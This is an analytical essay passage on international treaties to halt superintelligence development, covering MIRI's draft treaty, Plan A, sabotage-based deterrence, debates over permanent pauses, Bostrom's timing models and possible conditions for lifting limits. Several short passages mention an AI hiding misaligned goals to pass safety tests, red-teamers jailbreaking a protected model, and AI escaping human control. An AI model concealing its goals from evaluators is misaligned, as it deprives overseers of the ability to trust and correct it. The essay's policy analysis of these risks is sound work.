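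The most detailed rival to MIRI's treaty is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a "verified slowdown" in which AI development would take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Plan A's advocates say they have run several war games of regimes like MIRI's, which often broke down. They didn't explain how the regimes failed, and they prefer a different plan, so this is weak evidence. They also think governments could make such a regime harder to leave.

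Even Plan A's advocates aren't very confident that a slowdown would last. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, cites a co-author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. If that risk were constant, it would be about 7 percent a year, and the deal would have a one-in-eight chance of lasting thirty years intact.

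*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* also puts the risk of a secret project overtaking the deal at about 20 percent. Another team member estimates that a competent secret Chinese project could divert roughly 0.5 percent of the world's computing power. Half a percent of the 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI counted would be about 100,000, which is also the most that Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might hide. All these probabilities are guesses, but people who want such a deal consider an open breakdown more likely than successful cheating.

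One reason supporters of Plan A oppose stopping AI development completely is that treaties can't last forever. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* cites the START treaties, which fell apart after thirty years. They think it would be better to build superintelligence sooner, under good conditions, than later in a chaotic race. This argument depends on the safety work that governments could complete in the meantime. An AI treaty that lasted thirty years would be a great success, and MIRI's researchers would expect to learn far more in that time than in ten years.

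### Sanctions and force

Under MIRI's draft, a country accused of breaking the rules has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the governing council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. This procedure could work against a small country, but it could hardly work against the United States or China, because each has a veto on the council and another at the UN Security Council.

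Sanctions helped persuade Iran to negotiate over its nuclear program before 2015, but they didn't stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. They would do little to deter a government that thought superintelligence would soon make it richer and stronger than every other country. Sanctions usually take years to hurt, and a country that had kept its chips might need only months to build superintelligence.

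As a last resort, the draft allows "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. A single member could act without the council's prior approval if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence. The member would have to publish its reasons as soon as security allowed, say what would end the attack, and take no territory. The council would review the attack, and other members would promise not to retaliate against an attack that met these conditions.

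Scher and colleagues cite several precedents. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy Iranian centrifuges in 2010. A bombing campaign in 1998 aimed to weaken Iraq's weapons programmes after Iraq obstructed inspectors. They also cite the 2025 strikes on Iran.

None of these attacks was on a country with nuclear weapons. A strike on an American or Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war, and a treaty promise not to retaliate would offer little protection once the treaty had failed. Scher and colleagues argue that spelling out the threat makes it a better deterrent and harder to abuse. That is reasonable for smaller countries, but the most important violators would be the United States and China, which are supposed to enforce the treaty.

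### Mutual off-switches

Countries might be able to use off-switches to punish a violator without bombing it. Scher and colleagues suggest that American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's clusters, letting either side permanently shut down the other's chips. Chips could instead need licences from several countries, which would refuse to renew them if the owner's government left the agreement. Countries could also keep their chips on foreign soil, where others could confiscate or destroy them. MIRI's draft doesn't require any of these measures, because it uses only minimal deterrence.

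Plan A relies on them much more. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces, and China would build its new ones in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular licences from the other. If the deal collapsed, both countries would lose these data centres and fall back on smaller stocks of chips in "cold storage", sized to reflect the balance of power before the deal.

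Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* is sympathetic to the plan but doubts that the threat would hold. Plan A would pause progress in software from about 2030 while the world's computing power grew a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an explosion of AI progress about five times as fast. The speed-up would therefore be:

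- by 2033: 5<sup>2</sup> = 25 times
- by 2040: 5<sup>4</sup> ≈ 600 times

An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year without the deal could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Inspectors who needed several days to detect cheating might be too late. By then, the cheater might also have disabled its off-switches or copied its best models elsewhere.

Forethought is most concerned that nobody would carry out the threat to destroy both countries' data centres if one of them cheated. If the United States cheated, China could carry out the threat, with certain and enormous losses, or keep its own data centres and join the race. Destroying them would also leave China further behind. In 2040, it would have a little over half as much computing power as the United States with the data centres intact, but only a tenth as much if both had to rely on cold storage. Forethought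 suggests that highly reliable AI systems could make the decision without human approval, but this would give AI control over a very destructive decision in a regime meant to reduce the danger from AI.

This objection is strong against Plan A because the plan would let so many chips accumulate. It is weaker against MIRI's draft, which would forbid research on faster chips and let the council cap production. With fewer chips, a violator would need more time, and the other side would have less to lose by shutting everything down.

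### Threatened sabotage

Deterrence might work even without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that great powers would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting it gain a monopoly on superintelligence, because the rival might either dominate everyone or lose control of the system. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the situation between AI powers. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI.

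The sabotage could escalate in stages. Spies would begin by reading a company's internal messages. Hackers or insiders might then quietly spoil a training run. Because training is unpredictable, this would be easy to mistake for bad luck. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants would come next, then missiles, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Moving a data centre deep underground would offer limited protection, since construction would take three to five times as long and the project would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers.

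Hendrycks and colleagues think countries will break treaties that aren't backed by the threat of force, because each side will fear that the other is working in secret. Sabotage doesn't require anyone's consent, which is an advantage when the United States and China disagree even about what to call the technology.

The main problem is that deterring an AI project, unlike nuclear deterrence, requires a country to be willing to attack first, even though its rival could destroy its data centres in return. Nuclear deterrence persuades countries not to attack because they know the other side would strike back. Forethought makes this point about Plan A, but it applies at least as well here, where no treaty would define a violation. Leaders would have to decide from intelligence reports whether a rival's training run was dangerous enough to risk a war.

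Secret sabotage carries less risk of war, but it is a poor deterrent. A government that blames a failed training run on faulty software will fix the software and try again. Hendrycks and colleagues say that each side must know that the other is ready to act, which is hard to reconcile with attacks designed to look like accidents.

Chip monitoring could make this kind of standoff less dangerous. If inspectors could confirm that a data centre was running only chatbots, a rival would have less reason to attack it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to push countries toward such inspections, and suggest that joint off-switches could replace some of the sabotage. They don't intend the standoff to last for decades.

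## Whether a regime could or should be permanent

MIRI's researchers think a halt may have to last decades, and their draft treaty has no end date. Critics call such a ban "indefinite" and often argue against it as if it were permanent. "Indefinite" can mean at least four things, and an agreement can fit one meaning without fitting the others.

| What "indefinite" can mean | Example |
|---|---|
| The text sets no expiry date | The ABM Treaty, which ended after thirty years |
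| The text names no condition that would end the agreement | The UN Charter |
| The founders never want it to end | A ban on human cloning, for many of its supporters |
| It could actually last forever | None known |

It is normal for a treaty to have no expiry date or end condition. Finke surveyed treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found none that sets criteria for ending the whole treaty. Finke says that Scher and colleagues do suggest an end condition, which is an established consensus that there are working methods for aligning superintelligence (making it reliably do what people want). MIRI therefore wants a treaty that has no expiry date but can still end.

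In his 2023 essay, Matthew Barnett considers legal restrictions that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no predictable end date, "without necessarily lasting forever". He put the chance of such restrictions at between 10 and 50 percent. He also warned about a police state, but that warning concerns a much longer pause, so the warning and the estimate need separate evidence.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's case against permanence

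In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a monitoring regime can't and shouldn't last forever. They forecast that nobody can stop AI research completely, that someone would eventually get around a ban, and that a permanent regime would probably require draconian control. They also make the value judgment that humanity's descendants should be free to become more than people are today.

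They expect researchers to find much more efficient methods eventually, perhaps by better understanding existing language models. They think a partial understanding would come first, and that it would be enough to build far more efficient AI but not to align it.

This forecast is plausible, but continued research would defeat a regime only if progress eventually reached a dangerous level. In the earlier illustration, a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today and the regime fails when sixteen are enough. To last 200 years, the regime would have to hold efficiency gains below about 4.5 percent a year, whereas historically efficiency has roughly tripled each year. The regime could last forever only if a dangerous system required some minimum amount of computation that no discovery could reduce. Such a minimum may exist, but the human brain suggests that it is low.

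The forecast about evasion is partly a matter of arithmetic. If the chance of a successful violation is 1 percent every year, the chance of getting through 200 years without one is

0.99<sup>200</sup> ≈ 13 percent,

and over an endless period it falls to zero. But the risk need not stay constant. If it started at 1 percent a year and halved every decade, the regime would have about an 80 percent chance of never failing. Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right anyway, because better algorithms make evasion cheaper over time, which pushes the risk up.

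Their guess about draconian control depends heavily on the first forecast, because inspectors would have to look beyond chip factories and large data centres only if progress continued. The guess is also partly a value judgment, since people who agree on exactly what inspectors would do may still disagree about whether it is too much to accept in exchange for avoiding extinction.

Whether the ban should be permanent is also a value judgment. Yudkowsky and Soares would consider staying at humanity's present level a poor choice even if it required no repression. They think our descendants "deserve to become whatever they wish to be" and should explore the stars. No experiment could settle whether they are right, and someone content with a long human future on Earth could accept every forecast and still want the ban to stay.

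The judgment counts against freezing humanity's development, but not necessarily against permanently banning one dangerous kind of machine. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that society must either rush ahead with AI or fade out on a single planet. They hope biotechnology could make people much smarter, and if it did, people might reach the stars with the ban still in force.

People also disagree about who counts as a descendant. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay against pausing, points out that replacing humans feels like ending the world to us, but that hunter-gatherers might have felt the same about farming. The comparison is weak if AI kills people, since farmers were still human and many had hunter-gatherer ancestors. It is more relevant to a peaceful, gradual handover to AI, which some people would welcome and others would sacrifice almost anything to prevent.

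### Keeping the gates closed

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that governments should "close the gates" to superintelligence, which he calls a potential "replacement species". He would also bar any AI that combines great autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of the most capable people. His proposed cap on total computation starts at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's ceiling, and he proposes a separate limit on how fast a model may run.

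Finke cites Aguirre's original 2023 paper for the view that some AI should never be built, which would mean an agreement with no end condition. The 2025 version doesn't go that far, and says humanity may still choose to create such AI if it proves genuinely controllable. Aguirre adds that people might even decide to let machines run the world, if convinced the machines would do it better and treat people well. He insists that such a decision should follow deep scientific understanding and a global discussion.

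The essay's website, *Keep the Future Human*, is blunter: "We must not build AI to replace humans." It also promotes a newer essay in which Aguirre argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it to their makers. His position is best described as an indefinite ban, with the burden of proof on anyone who wants to lift it.

Aguirre doesn't expect chip limits to work forever. If better algorithms made the limits useless, governments would have to regulate what AI systems can do. He and Yudkowsky therefore agree that a chip regime would be temporary. They differ mainly in how eager they are for what might follow.

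A permanent regulator is also different from a permanent ban. Aguirre's regulatory models include the American agencies that regulate aircraft and medicines. Neither agency has an end date, but new drugs are still approved. In the discussion under *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, one commenter wanted restrictions to last "forever" on any system that wasn't "pretty rigorously provably safe". That rule would be permanent, but it would allow some AI if somebody could meet the standard.

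### How a pause could become permanent

Barnett doubts that anyone could prove an AI system safe, because it might hide its intentions even under close examination. He thinks such proof may be impossible for decades, or perhaps centuries. Governments that demanded it would therefore keep extending a temporary pause.

He describes three ways a pause could become entrenched. Governments could write an open-ended ban into law, as many have done with human cloning. They could extend a short one, as Germany did after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, when a three-month moratorium became part of a complete exit from nuclear power. Or they could regulate so strictly that the effect is the same as a ban. Building nuclear plants remained legal in the United States, for example, but the country's nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990.

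Barnett also gives examples of temporary pauses that ended. Scientists paused work on recombinant DNA in 1974 and soon resumed it. An American moratorium in 2014 on experiments that make viruses more dangerous also ended. The examples on both sides are too few to estimate the odds for AI, but they show that calling a ban temporary does little to determine whether it will end.

The build-up of chips that Forethought fears under Plan A could also make a pause harder to end. If chips and algorithms kept improving while large training runs were illegal, each year of the ban would make the jump at its end bigger and give governments more reason to fear lifting it. Like Forethought's objection, this applies less to MIRI's draft.

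The most extreme version involves a world government. Barnett thinks that countries would have an enormous incentive to defect, much larger than the incentive to become a tax haven, and that only a very strong global authority could stop them for long. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he adds that after centuries of such rule, people might come to see technological stagnation as natural and desirable. He doesn't find this outcome particularly plausible. Nora Belrose, who cites him in *AI pause will likely backfire*, is more worried and considers permanent global tyranny an existential risk in itself.

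Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, suggests that a regime could also become permanent through repeated delay. Governments could put off each launch date as it arrived, like a swimmer who has resolved to go in but stands at the edge of cold water thinking "not yet". Delay could be endless even if no one wavered. Leaders who are neither very old nor very ill have good personal reasons to wait a few decades, and by then new leaders have the same reasons. Competition normally prevents this because somebody else goes ahead, but a single international body with broad discretion would have no competitor.

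One commenter who replied to Barnett thought that countries would abandon a pause long before they accepted totalitarianism. Barnett answered that about 26 percent of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies. This figure shows that tyranny is common, but not that democracies would adopt it to enforce a chip treaty.

Scott Alexander, in *Pause For Thought* (2023), calls the fear of world dictatorship "silly". He argues that global treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or because they don't work, and that voters would turn against a ban once it affected their laptops. But one of his examples supports Barnett. He says California has effectively banned building houses through ordinary laws and local objections, which people a century ago would have thought required a very competent police state.

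David Manheim, another participant in the 2023 debate, was convinced that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. *Pause For Thought* quotes him doubting that a policy would stay in place indefinitely once people agreed it was irrelevant. He is surely right about that case, but Barnett worries that people would never agree it was irrelevant. Other replies pointed out that safety research could continue during a pause, and that governments could permit particular kinds of AI as experts came to trust them. One reader thought a pause of several decades would be worthwhile if it gave even a 20 percent chance of being 80 percent sure that AI was safe.

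An AI treaty seems more likely to collapse than to become permanent, because governments want advanced AI far more than they want human cloning. Barnett's warning matters most if enforcement succeeds everywhere, which is what MIRI wants.

### The cost of waiting

Superintelligence might cure diseases and slow ageing, so delaying it could lead to more deaths. Aguirre accepts that slower cures are "a real cost" of preventing its development. How much this should count depends on whether morality is mainly about people who already exist or about everyone who could exist.

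Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, begins with everyone who could. Our galaxy belongs to the Virgo Supercluster, which has roughly 10<sup>13</sup> stars. Suppose that each star could support 10<sup>10</sup> people and that a life lasts a century, or about 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds. Each second of delay in settling the supercluster then costs

10<sup>13</sup> × 10<sup>10</sup> ÷ (3 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> potential lives.

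If computers built around the stars ran simulated people instead, the loss would be about 10<sup>29</sup> lives a second.

These numbers look like an argument for hurrying, but Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades wastes a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction wastes all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of

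0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10 million years.

By the same reasoning, a truly permanent ban would be a mistake. Bostrom counts anything that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. On this view, a pause would do more harm than good if it lowered the risk of extinction by five percentage points but added a six-point risk that humanity would never develop the technology to leave Earth.

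Barnett objects to the assumptions behind the 10 million years. The calculation assumes that people alive today are replaceable, that the value of resources is proportional to their amount, and that distant lives count fully. It also assumes that a long delay wouldn't change what sort of civilization eventually emerged. He finds this hard to believe, because anyone who fears that AI could lose humanity's values should fear the same of thousands of years of cultural change. This is a good objection to waiting millions of years, but it has little force against a delay of thirty years.

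The 2003 paper already conceded that speed matters more if only people who exist now, or who will exist anyway, count. Bostrom works out this view in the 2026 paper. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a risk *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

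(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 97 percent.

This figure comes from comparing an immediate launch with never launching, and from the assumption of 1,400 years of life. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

A more realistic model lets safety research reduce the risk over time. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the fall in risk saves more expected years of life than ordinary deaths cost. The best delay is

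*t* = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p*(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) ÷ (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)],

where *p* is the risk at the start, *r* is how fast it falls, *m*<sub>0</sub> is today's death rate (1 in 40 a year) and *m*<sub>1</sub> is the death rate afterwards (1 in 1,400). If the formula gives zero or less, the best time is now. The table shows some results.

| Risk at the start | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
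|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9 years | 4 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 5 years |

Even in this model, MIRI's wait of several decades thus makes sense if the danger is extreme and safety research is slow. But the model still implies that people should launch after 31 years, when the risk would have fallen only to 69 percent. Anyone who cares about future generations, or about humanity's survival, would find that absurd.

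Bostrom also tries versions in which people value the near future more or are reluctant to gamble, and most of the delays remain fairly short. He summarizes the practical upshot as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers would move quickly until they had a system capable of becoming superintelligent, then pause for months or a few years to test it. MIRI's treaty would stop them long before they had such a system, because MIRI doesn't trust anyone to pause in time.

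People's interests also differ. Someone who is old or seriously ill has little to lose from an early launch, while a healthy young person has time to wait. Medical progress without superintelligence would make waiting less harmful for everybody. Bostrom thinks that if ageing slowed dramatically within five years, it could make sense to launch in fifty years. He doesn't estimate how likely such a slowdown is. Aguirre is hopeful that narrower AI tools can speed up medicine, and notes that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4. Bostrom replies in effect that clinical trials would still take years.

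Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, annoyed some of his admirers. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström counts it as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In the online discussion of the paper, a critic expected people to quote it as a case for acceleration despite its caveats. Bostrom answered that he wouldn't argue that looking only at existing people is the correct approach, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view.

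That seems a fair way to use the model. The deaths count against a long ban, and its supporters often say too little about them. But the model leaves out every future generation, so it can't settle whether to risk all of them.

### Two hundred years without progress

Suppose a chip treaty takes effect in 2027 and still works in 2227. Inspectors have caught every serious violation and nobody has built superintelligence, but researchers know no more about making it safe than they did in 2027.

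This history is very unlikely. One Plan A author put the risk of an international slowdown breaking down at 50% per decade. At that rate, the chance of lasting 200 years is about one in a million. The case is still useful because it removes the practical objections and leaves the disagreement about values.

If a regime lasted from 2027 to 2227, Yudkowsky and Soares would have lost some confidence in their forecasts. Historians could check whether the regime had needed draconian control, though two centuries wouldn't show that it could last forever. Yudkowsky and Soares presumably still wouldn't want to launch a superintelligence, since they would expect it to be as deadly in 2227 as in 2027. They would look for another way forward, such as making people smarter. Their view that a regime shouldn't last forever therefore doesn't determine when it should end.

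Aguirre's conditions would also be unmet, so the gates would stay closed. This would be close to the permanent pause Barnett warned about. At today's rate, about 12 billion people would have died in the meantime, though nobody could know how many of them superintelligence would have saved or killed.

In Bostrom's model of existing people, waiting without progress is never the best choice. People should launch on the first day if the risk is below 97 percent and never launch if it is higher. The people alive in 2227 would face the same choice.

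Bostrom's older argument doesn't justify the 200-year delay either, at least in hindsight, because the delay did not reduce the risk. Other dangers would have continued, and if they carried a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, the total would reach 18 percent over two centuries. Alexander is much more pessimistic in *Pause For Thought*, where he gives humanity more than a 50 percent chance of ruin or steep decline within a hundred years if it never gets AI. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, from 2021, found that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity.

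Someone who counts all possible lives and is certain that safety will never improve might accept even terrible odds, because a 10 percent chance of an enormous future is better than none. But if there is a reasonable chance of a breakthrough in the next few centuries, the same person should keep waiting, because 200 years is very little compared with 10 million.

Two centuries of failed safety research under the treaty would be poor evidence that safe superintelligence is impossible, because the ban itself might have caused the failure. Bostrom expects the fastest progress on safety once researchers can study a finished system, and the treaty would have kept them from ever having one. Belrose similarly argued in 2023 that theorizing before advanced models existed had led the field into dead ends.

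The failure would be a good reason to let researchers try something different, such as supervised experiments on somewhat stronger models, before anyone launched a superintelligence or renewed the ban for another 200 years. Yudkowsky and Soares would object that such experiments can't solve the main problem, because humanity has to get the step to superintelligence right on the first try. The experiments would also bring that step closer, so governments would need to decide in advance where to stop them.

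## How a regime could be brought to an end

If a chip treaty isn't meant to last forever, its members need to know what would end it. Finke distinguishes relaxation conditions, which loosen the limits once they are met, for example by raising the training threshold, from termination conditions, which end the agreement permanently. Relaxation can have the same effect as termination if the threshold rises so high that nobody can afford to reach it.

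None of the treaties that Finke surveyed sets criteria for its own termination, so the drafters of an AI treaty would have little precedent to follow.

Finke assumes an agreement to cap training computation that the NATO countries and China have signed and a few weaker countries have not. Because members can't switch off each other's chips, little besides their reputation holds them to the agreement.

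### Four tests

A good condition for ending the regime is accurate if it is met when the dangers of AI have fallen and not before. It has to stay accurate while people try to game it. AI companies would gain a great deal from larger training runs and would work hard to satisfy the letter of any condition, even if the dangers remained. Others might try to keep the treaty in force after AI had become safe.

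A condition is verifiable if members can agree on whether it has come true, using evidence they all trust. Verifiability often conflicts with accuracy. For example, anyone can check whether a date has passed, but the date has nothing to do with safety.

A condition preserves sovereignty if it leaves a country a plausible way out when its view of AI changes. Countries with no way out are more likely to cheat. The last test is whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

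Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, when that fear led them to accept international inspectors. It also assumes that they expect AI to make them much richer, so they have more to gain from knowing when they can safely relax the limits. Less frightened governments might well put sovereignty first.

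| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
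| Members write the conditions later | – | High | – | Medium |

These scores are one researcher's judgments, and they don't entirely match the text, where Finke calls the precedent for having no condition low. Two scores in the last row are blank because they would depend on what the members eventually wrote. No condition scores high on both accuracy and verifiability. Only progress in preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, scores high on accuracy, and no earlier treaty offers much of a model for it.

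### What could trigger a change

A fixed term is the simplest option. When it runs out, members hold a conference and vote on whether to extend the treaty. But companies that expected it to lapse would spend the last years preparing for huge training runs, and lobbyists would know when to apply pressure. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, had a minimum term of about fourteen years. After that, two years' notice from any member would end it for everybody, and Japan gave notice as soon as it could.

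Members could instead review the limits every year or two and keep them until they agreed on a change. This would avoid a sudden end, but members would still need a standard for judging progress. Without one, they could easily postpone the decision every time, as Bostrom fears.

A council of experts could supply the standard, perhaps by estimating the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the treaty. Governments might not accept the estimate as decisive, because one may worry more about unemployment than extinction and another may tolerate more risk than the council does. The experts might also disagree with each other. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences in which 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms people at everything. Whoever appointed the council could therefore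 strongly influence its verdict.

Finke suggests that the council could rule on narrower questions, much as mathematicians judge solutions to a list of famous problems. The most demanding item would be a proof of safety. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed in 2023 that researchers extract the algorithms from a trained network and prove that they meet a formal safety requirement. Many developers treat this as unachievable. Even a valid proof would cover only the written requirement, and "doesn't harm people" is very hard to define mathematically.

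Tests are easier to run. In one experiment, people spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to get a protected model to give harmful answers to ten test questions. None succeeded on all ten, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A test like this shows only that nobody has broken the system yet, and it is even weaker evidence about a system that is trying to pass. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warns that a capable AI with the wrong goals may realize this and hide it until it no longer needs to.

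Researchers could look inside the model instead. Some are trying to list every concept a model uses and explain its answers using those concepts. A complete list would be major progress, but researchers haven't agreed on how to turn it into a pass-or-fail test.

A safety case combines several kinds of evidence into an argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. This is more flexible than a single test, but somebody has to judge the argument. A critic in the online discussion of Plan A said that writing regulations that distinguish good safety cases from bad ones is "essentially an unsolved problem".

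Other conditions for ending the regime concern society more than the technology. Each government could be required to submit a plan for dealing with mass unemployment and the effects of advanced AI on foreign relations. Inspectors could easily check that governments had submitted their plans, but not that the plans would work. Members could also wait for a long period without serious AI incidents before ending the regime. A database that Finke cites lists 370 incidents in 2025 and attributes 211 of them to malicious people. Someone who wanted to keep the treaty in force could cause incidents deliberately. Even a decade without serious incidents under strict limits would be poor evidence about what would happen without those limits.

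The most practical form of relaxation is probably to raise the training threshold in steps. MIRI's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is about 500 times lower than the online critic's figure for the largest run so far. If the council tripled the ceiling every year, it would reach that level in

log 500 ÷ log 3 ≈ 5.7 years.

Models would improve faster than the ceiling rose, because better algorithms get more out of the same computation. If algorithms improved at a quarter of their historical pace of threefold a year, they would add about a third each year, so the effect would be closer to a fourfold rise. At the full pace, a fixed ceiling would have the same effect as one that tripled every year with no progress in algorithms.

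Relaxing the limits in steps gives people time to study each generation of models before allowing the next. The next generation could still be dangerous, even if every earlier one seemed fine. A step can also be hard to reverse, because governments can lower a threshold again but can't recall a model that has leaked.

### Five years to write the conditions

Finke recommends postponing the choice. The limits would start immediately, and members would set up an organization to propose conditions for relaxing them. Those conditions would have to address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society. The first agreement would end after five years. If members hadn't accepted the conditions by then, they could extend the treaty for another two years or let it end.

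Finke's proposal is modeled on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed countries to research without requiring them to cut ozone-depleting chemicals. The Montreal Protocol added the cuts two years later. AI advances much faster than the ozone layer thinned, so Finke would set the limits first and postpone only the conditions for lifting them. Waiting to set those conditions would also let the organization see how the limits affected safety research.

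Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially but might be too short. A bigger problem is that an extension would need members' agreement, so a government that wanted to resume the race could block it by refusing. Finke suggests that a chosen subset of members could approve the conditions, but any workable subset would have to include the United States and China, which are the most likely to disagree.

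The opposite default would keep the limits until members agreed to relax them. This protects against a hasty end, but it would let a single country that liked the limits hold all the others to them. The choice of default probably matters more than whether the first period lasts five years or eight. Someone who fears extinction should want the limits to continue by default, while someone who fears a permanent ban should want them to expire unless members agree to renew them.

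### An example: China says its new system is safe

Suppose MIRI's treaty has been in force for six years. A Chinese company has trained, with permission, a model just under the ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, using a new method that seems to make models reliably honest. The Chinese government presents the results and asks to raise the ceiling to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP so that the company can train a larger version.

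The file contains months of tests on the small model, an analysis of its inner workings and a safety case for it. Nobody can test the larger model, because the treaty forbids training it. The council could allow a single supervised training run at an isolated site and decide afterwards whether anyone may use the result, but the run itself would carry some of the risk it was meant to measure.

The treaty's technical body would examine the evidence, and the governing council would presumably decide. The United States has a veto on the council, and its interests aren't limited to safety.

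| Who | What a yes would bring | What a no would bring |
|---|---|---|
| China | Better AI and perhaps a lead | A reason to leave the treaty |
| United States | A stronger rival, unless it gets the method too | More time to catch up |
| American AI companies | Larger runs, if the new ceiling applies to everyone | Protection from a Chinese competitor |
| Countries without a veto | Some of the risk and perhaps some of the benefits | Continued limits that they can't change |

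Washington might therefore reject a safe system because it was Chinese, or approve a dangerous one because American companies also wanted a higher ceiling, so its vote would be poor evidence of whether the system was safe. Publishing the method and raising the ceiling for both countries at once would remove much of the incentive to vote strategically, but it would also spread any dangerous flaw in the method.

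China could also try again. Suppose that reviewers miss a dangerous system 5 percent of the time and that their mistakes are independent. If they receive twenty applications for dangerous systems over the years, the chance that they approve at least one is

1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 64 percent.

A treaty to prevent extinction would need reviewers who are wrong far less than 5 percent of the time. The council could limit how often anyone may apply, or require applicants to explain what went wrong the last time. But it still couldn't measure the error rate, because it would discover its worst mistakes only after making them.

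### MIRI's conditions

Scher and colleagues give four examples of conditions that could justify lifting the restrictions:

- alignment researchers have a record of solving problems for years;
- experts agree that the methods work for superintelligence;
- strong controls prevent misuse and keep dangerous AI from spreading;
- a cautious global AI project exists, under international monitoring.

World leaders could add other conditions, such as a solution to mass unemployment or to the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues say the exact details are open to debate, and they don't specify how many years would count as a track record or who would certify a consensus.

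The first two conditions fit the danger best, but a record of solving problems in weak models may not carry over to superintelligence. Finke notes that the global project could become powerful compared with any one member, which gives governments a reason not to create it. If the treaty couldn't end until a particular country joined the project, that country could keep the treaty in force by staying out.

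The stages in MIRI's draft lead up to the full treaty, starting with transparency and confidence-building. In an online discussion of the paper, a contributor called the full agreement the last step, or the second-to-last before AI progress resumes.

The treaty might also end before anyone had met the conditions. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may someday have to weigh the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence against the risk of cancelling the treaty and building it themselves. Leaders who cancelled the treaty for this reason would be acting out of fear, with the safety problem still unsolved.

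### Smarter researchers

Yudkowsky and Soares hope that biotechnology will make it possible to end the regime. In *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that scientists rely too much on trial and error for a problem that humanity has to solve on the first try. They want time to make people much more intelligent, producing researchers so clear-headed that they would never expect an engineering project to finish on time and within budget unless it actually would.

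Slightly smarter people are not an extinction risk in the way that slightly smarter AI might be, but enhancing human intelligence is slow. In the online discussion of Plan A, one advocate of genetic enhancement thought that choosing or changing embryos' genes could very probably raise intelligence by two standard deviations, or 30 IQ points, and possibly by much more. Another participant thought such methods would probably work within a couple of decades, but expected enhancing adults to be a lot harder and called an earlier proposal of their own "very overly optimistic".

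If the technology were ready in ten years, the first children would need about another 25 years to grow up and become researchers. If a regime were as likely to break down as one Plan A author estimated, it would have about a 9 percent chance of lasting that long.

MIRI would dispute the rate, and enhancing adults would shorten the wait. Even so, people who favour this route need a regime that lasts much longer than most arms control treaties have. They also have to hope that the people with enhanced intelligence work on alignment. Some of them might work on better AI algorithms instead, which could make the regime harder to enforce just as a way to end it was becoming available.

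### Building under supervision

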